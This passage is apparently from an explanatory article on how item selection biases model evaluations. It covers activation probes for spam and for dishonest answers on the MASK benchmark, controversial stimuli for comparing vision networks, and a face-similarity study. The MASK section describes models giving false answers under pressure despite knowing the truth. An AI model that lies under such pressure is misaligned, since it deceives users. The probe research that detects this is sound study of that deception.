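Reading the strongest examples is still useful for finding an explanation to test, and it directly shows what activates the unit most in a particular dataset.

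### Items the model already gets right

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, select items by a model's response for a different reason. They want to detect rare bad behaviour from a language model's internal states when researchers have thousands of good examples but only a few bad ones. They train probes to recognise spam emails and dishonest answers, and keep only items for which the model knows the correct answer.

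For spam, they ask the model whether each email is spam and compare the scores it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They keep an email only if the correct answer scores higher.

For honesty, the researchers use a benchmark called MASK. The model first answers a factual question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, phrased in several neutral ways. It then answers under pressure, for instance after a prompt mentions a boss who insists on the wrong year. The researchers keep a question only if the model answered the neutral versions correctly, and they train the probe on the model's internal states during the dishonest answer.

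The filter makes good sense for honesty because it avoids confusing mistakes with lies. A model that never learned the right year is only mistaken when it states the wrong one. The filtered test is narrower, but it is a good way to measure whether a probe can detect if a model that has learned the truth is stating it.

The filter is slightly too narrow even for that purpose, because a model can also lie about something it has a false belief about. Suppose it consistently dates the Eiffel Tower to 1887 when asked neutrally, but to 1905 under pressure. The second answer contradicts its belief, but the filter drops the question because 1887 is wrong too. Filtering for consistent answers instead of correct ones would keep the question.

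The spam filter is harder to justify as a test of general performance. It removes the emails that the model misclassifies, and a probe that reads the same model's internal states will probably have trouble with many of those too. Suppose the filter drops a tenth of the emails, and a probe is right on 95% of the rest but only 30% of the dropped ones. The probe's accuracy over all the emails is then 88.5%. The paper doesn't report how many emails the filter removed, and a reader would need that number and the probe's score on the removed emails to work out the selection gap.

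The filtered spam test also can't show that a probe is better than asking the model. The filter kept only emails the model classified correctly, so asking would score 100% by construction. A test of a dishonesty probe doesn't have that limitation, because asking the model under pressure produces the false answer.

The researchers call their spam threshold permissive because it keeps emails on which the model barely prefers the correct answer. They suggest requiring a stronger preference in future. This would give a cleaner set of confident beliefs but, like stricter colour calibration, would probably leave easier items. Researchers who use a stricter threshold should therefore also report the pass rate.

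Their main result compares training methods. The filter is less likely to bias this comparison than a single accuracy figure, because it does so only if one method's advantage differs between easy and hard items. With one to ten bad examples, adding many good ones raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on emails and 0.055 on MASK. The gain was only 0.012 when the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages.

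### Items on which models disagree

All the selections so far favour items that produce a strong, consistent or correct response. An experimenter can also choose items that two models respond to differently. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) introduced this method for comparing neural networks as models of human vision. If one network classifies an image as a 3 and another classifies it as a 7, at least one of them must differ from people, however people classify it. Ordinary images often can't separate the networks, because well-trained networks classify nearly all of them the same way.

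Golan and colleagues made their images by starting from random noise and changing it step by step to increase a score. For networks A and B and the digits 3 and 7, the score is the smallest of four numbers:

- A's probability that the image contains a 3
- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 7
- B's probability that it contains a 7
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 3

Because the score is the smallest number, an image scores well only if both networks are confident in contradictory answers. People then rated how likely each image was to contain each digit, and the researchers measured how closely each network's probabilities matched those ratings.

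Accuracy on items like these is a poor guide to accuracy in general. Suppose A misclassifies 100 of 10,000 ordinary images and B misclassifies 200. They give the same wrong answer to 50 images and are never both wrong on any other. They therefore disagree on 200 images, of which A classifies 150 correctly and B the other 50, so their accuracy is 75% and 25% on these images but 99% and 98% on the full set.

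| Images | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| The 200 on which they disagree | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

Both networks are excellent, but B looks terrible on the selected images. Two networks that disagree can't both be right, so their accuracies on such images can never add up to more than 100%. The selected images do preserve the direction of the difference, because images on which the networks agree contribute nothing to it. This gives an exact relation:

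> overall difference = share of images with disagreement × difference on those images

Here that is 2% × 50 points, or 1 point. An experimenter who can count all the disagreements therefore needs correct labels for only 200 images, not 10,000, to learn which network is better and by how much. But those labels would not reveal the 50 mistakes that both networks share, so the experimenter can't calculate either network's overall accuracy from them.

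The relation doesn't hold for images made to cause disagreement, because they aren't a known share of any natural population. Even the direction of the difference can change. In Golan and colleagues' digit experiment, 30 people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. A network that models how images of each digit are generated predicted people's ratings best overall, but several networks trained only to classify digits predicted ratings of the ordinary images better. In a second experiment, with photographs of objects, the network that predicted best on ordinary images was again not the one that predicted best overall. Golan and colleagues concluded that no network they tested works like human vision throughout.

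Guo, Schütt and colleagues ran a larger test with a better comparison in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026). They trained six networks of the same design on different tasks, such as identifying people, classifying objects and working out the shape and lighting of a face. They asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked, and measured how well each network predicted the order.

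Each set of controversial faces began as one of the random sets. The researchers then changed the faces until the networks' predictions diverged, so any difference in results between the two sets comes from those changes. They did this for three families of faces: computer-generated heads seen from the front, the same kind of heads seen from different angles, and photorealistic faces from an image generator.

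No two networks differed significantly on random frontal faces, but on controversial ones two of the six did significantly worse than the other four. For heads at different angles, the gap between two of the networks grew from 0.07 with random faces to 0.31 with controversial ones, on the study's correlation scale. Within each family the ranking stayed largely the same, so the selection made existing differences easier to detect. But the random sets, not the controversial ones, are the right source for estimating how much the two networks differ on ordinary faces. On frontal faces, the controversial sets also widened the gap between the best network and the best possible prediction of people's judgments, so they make the networks look worse than random faces would.

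The networks chose the faces and people supplied the judgments, so luck in the judgments could not have affected the selection. For each person, the researchers used the layer of each network that best predicted the judgments of the other people who saw the same faces, so luck in that person's own judgments could not have affected the choice of layer either.

The researchers trained three copies of each network from different random starting points. The first simulated people's responses while the faces were being optimised. The second helped to shape the faces, and the researchers later compared how well each network's second copy predicted the real judgments. They used the third, which played no part in the optimisation, to check that the finished sets could identify which kind of network had produced a set of simulated responses. Some quirks of the second copy may still have influenced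 both the faces and its score. Scoring the third copy against the human judgments would test for this influence without any new participants.

The family of faces affected the result more than how the faces were selected. The network that estimates shape and lighting was among the best on computer-generated heads, but a network trained to identify people in real photographs did best on photorealistic faces. A network that clearly performs best on controversial faces from one family can therefore do worse than others on faces from another family.
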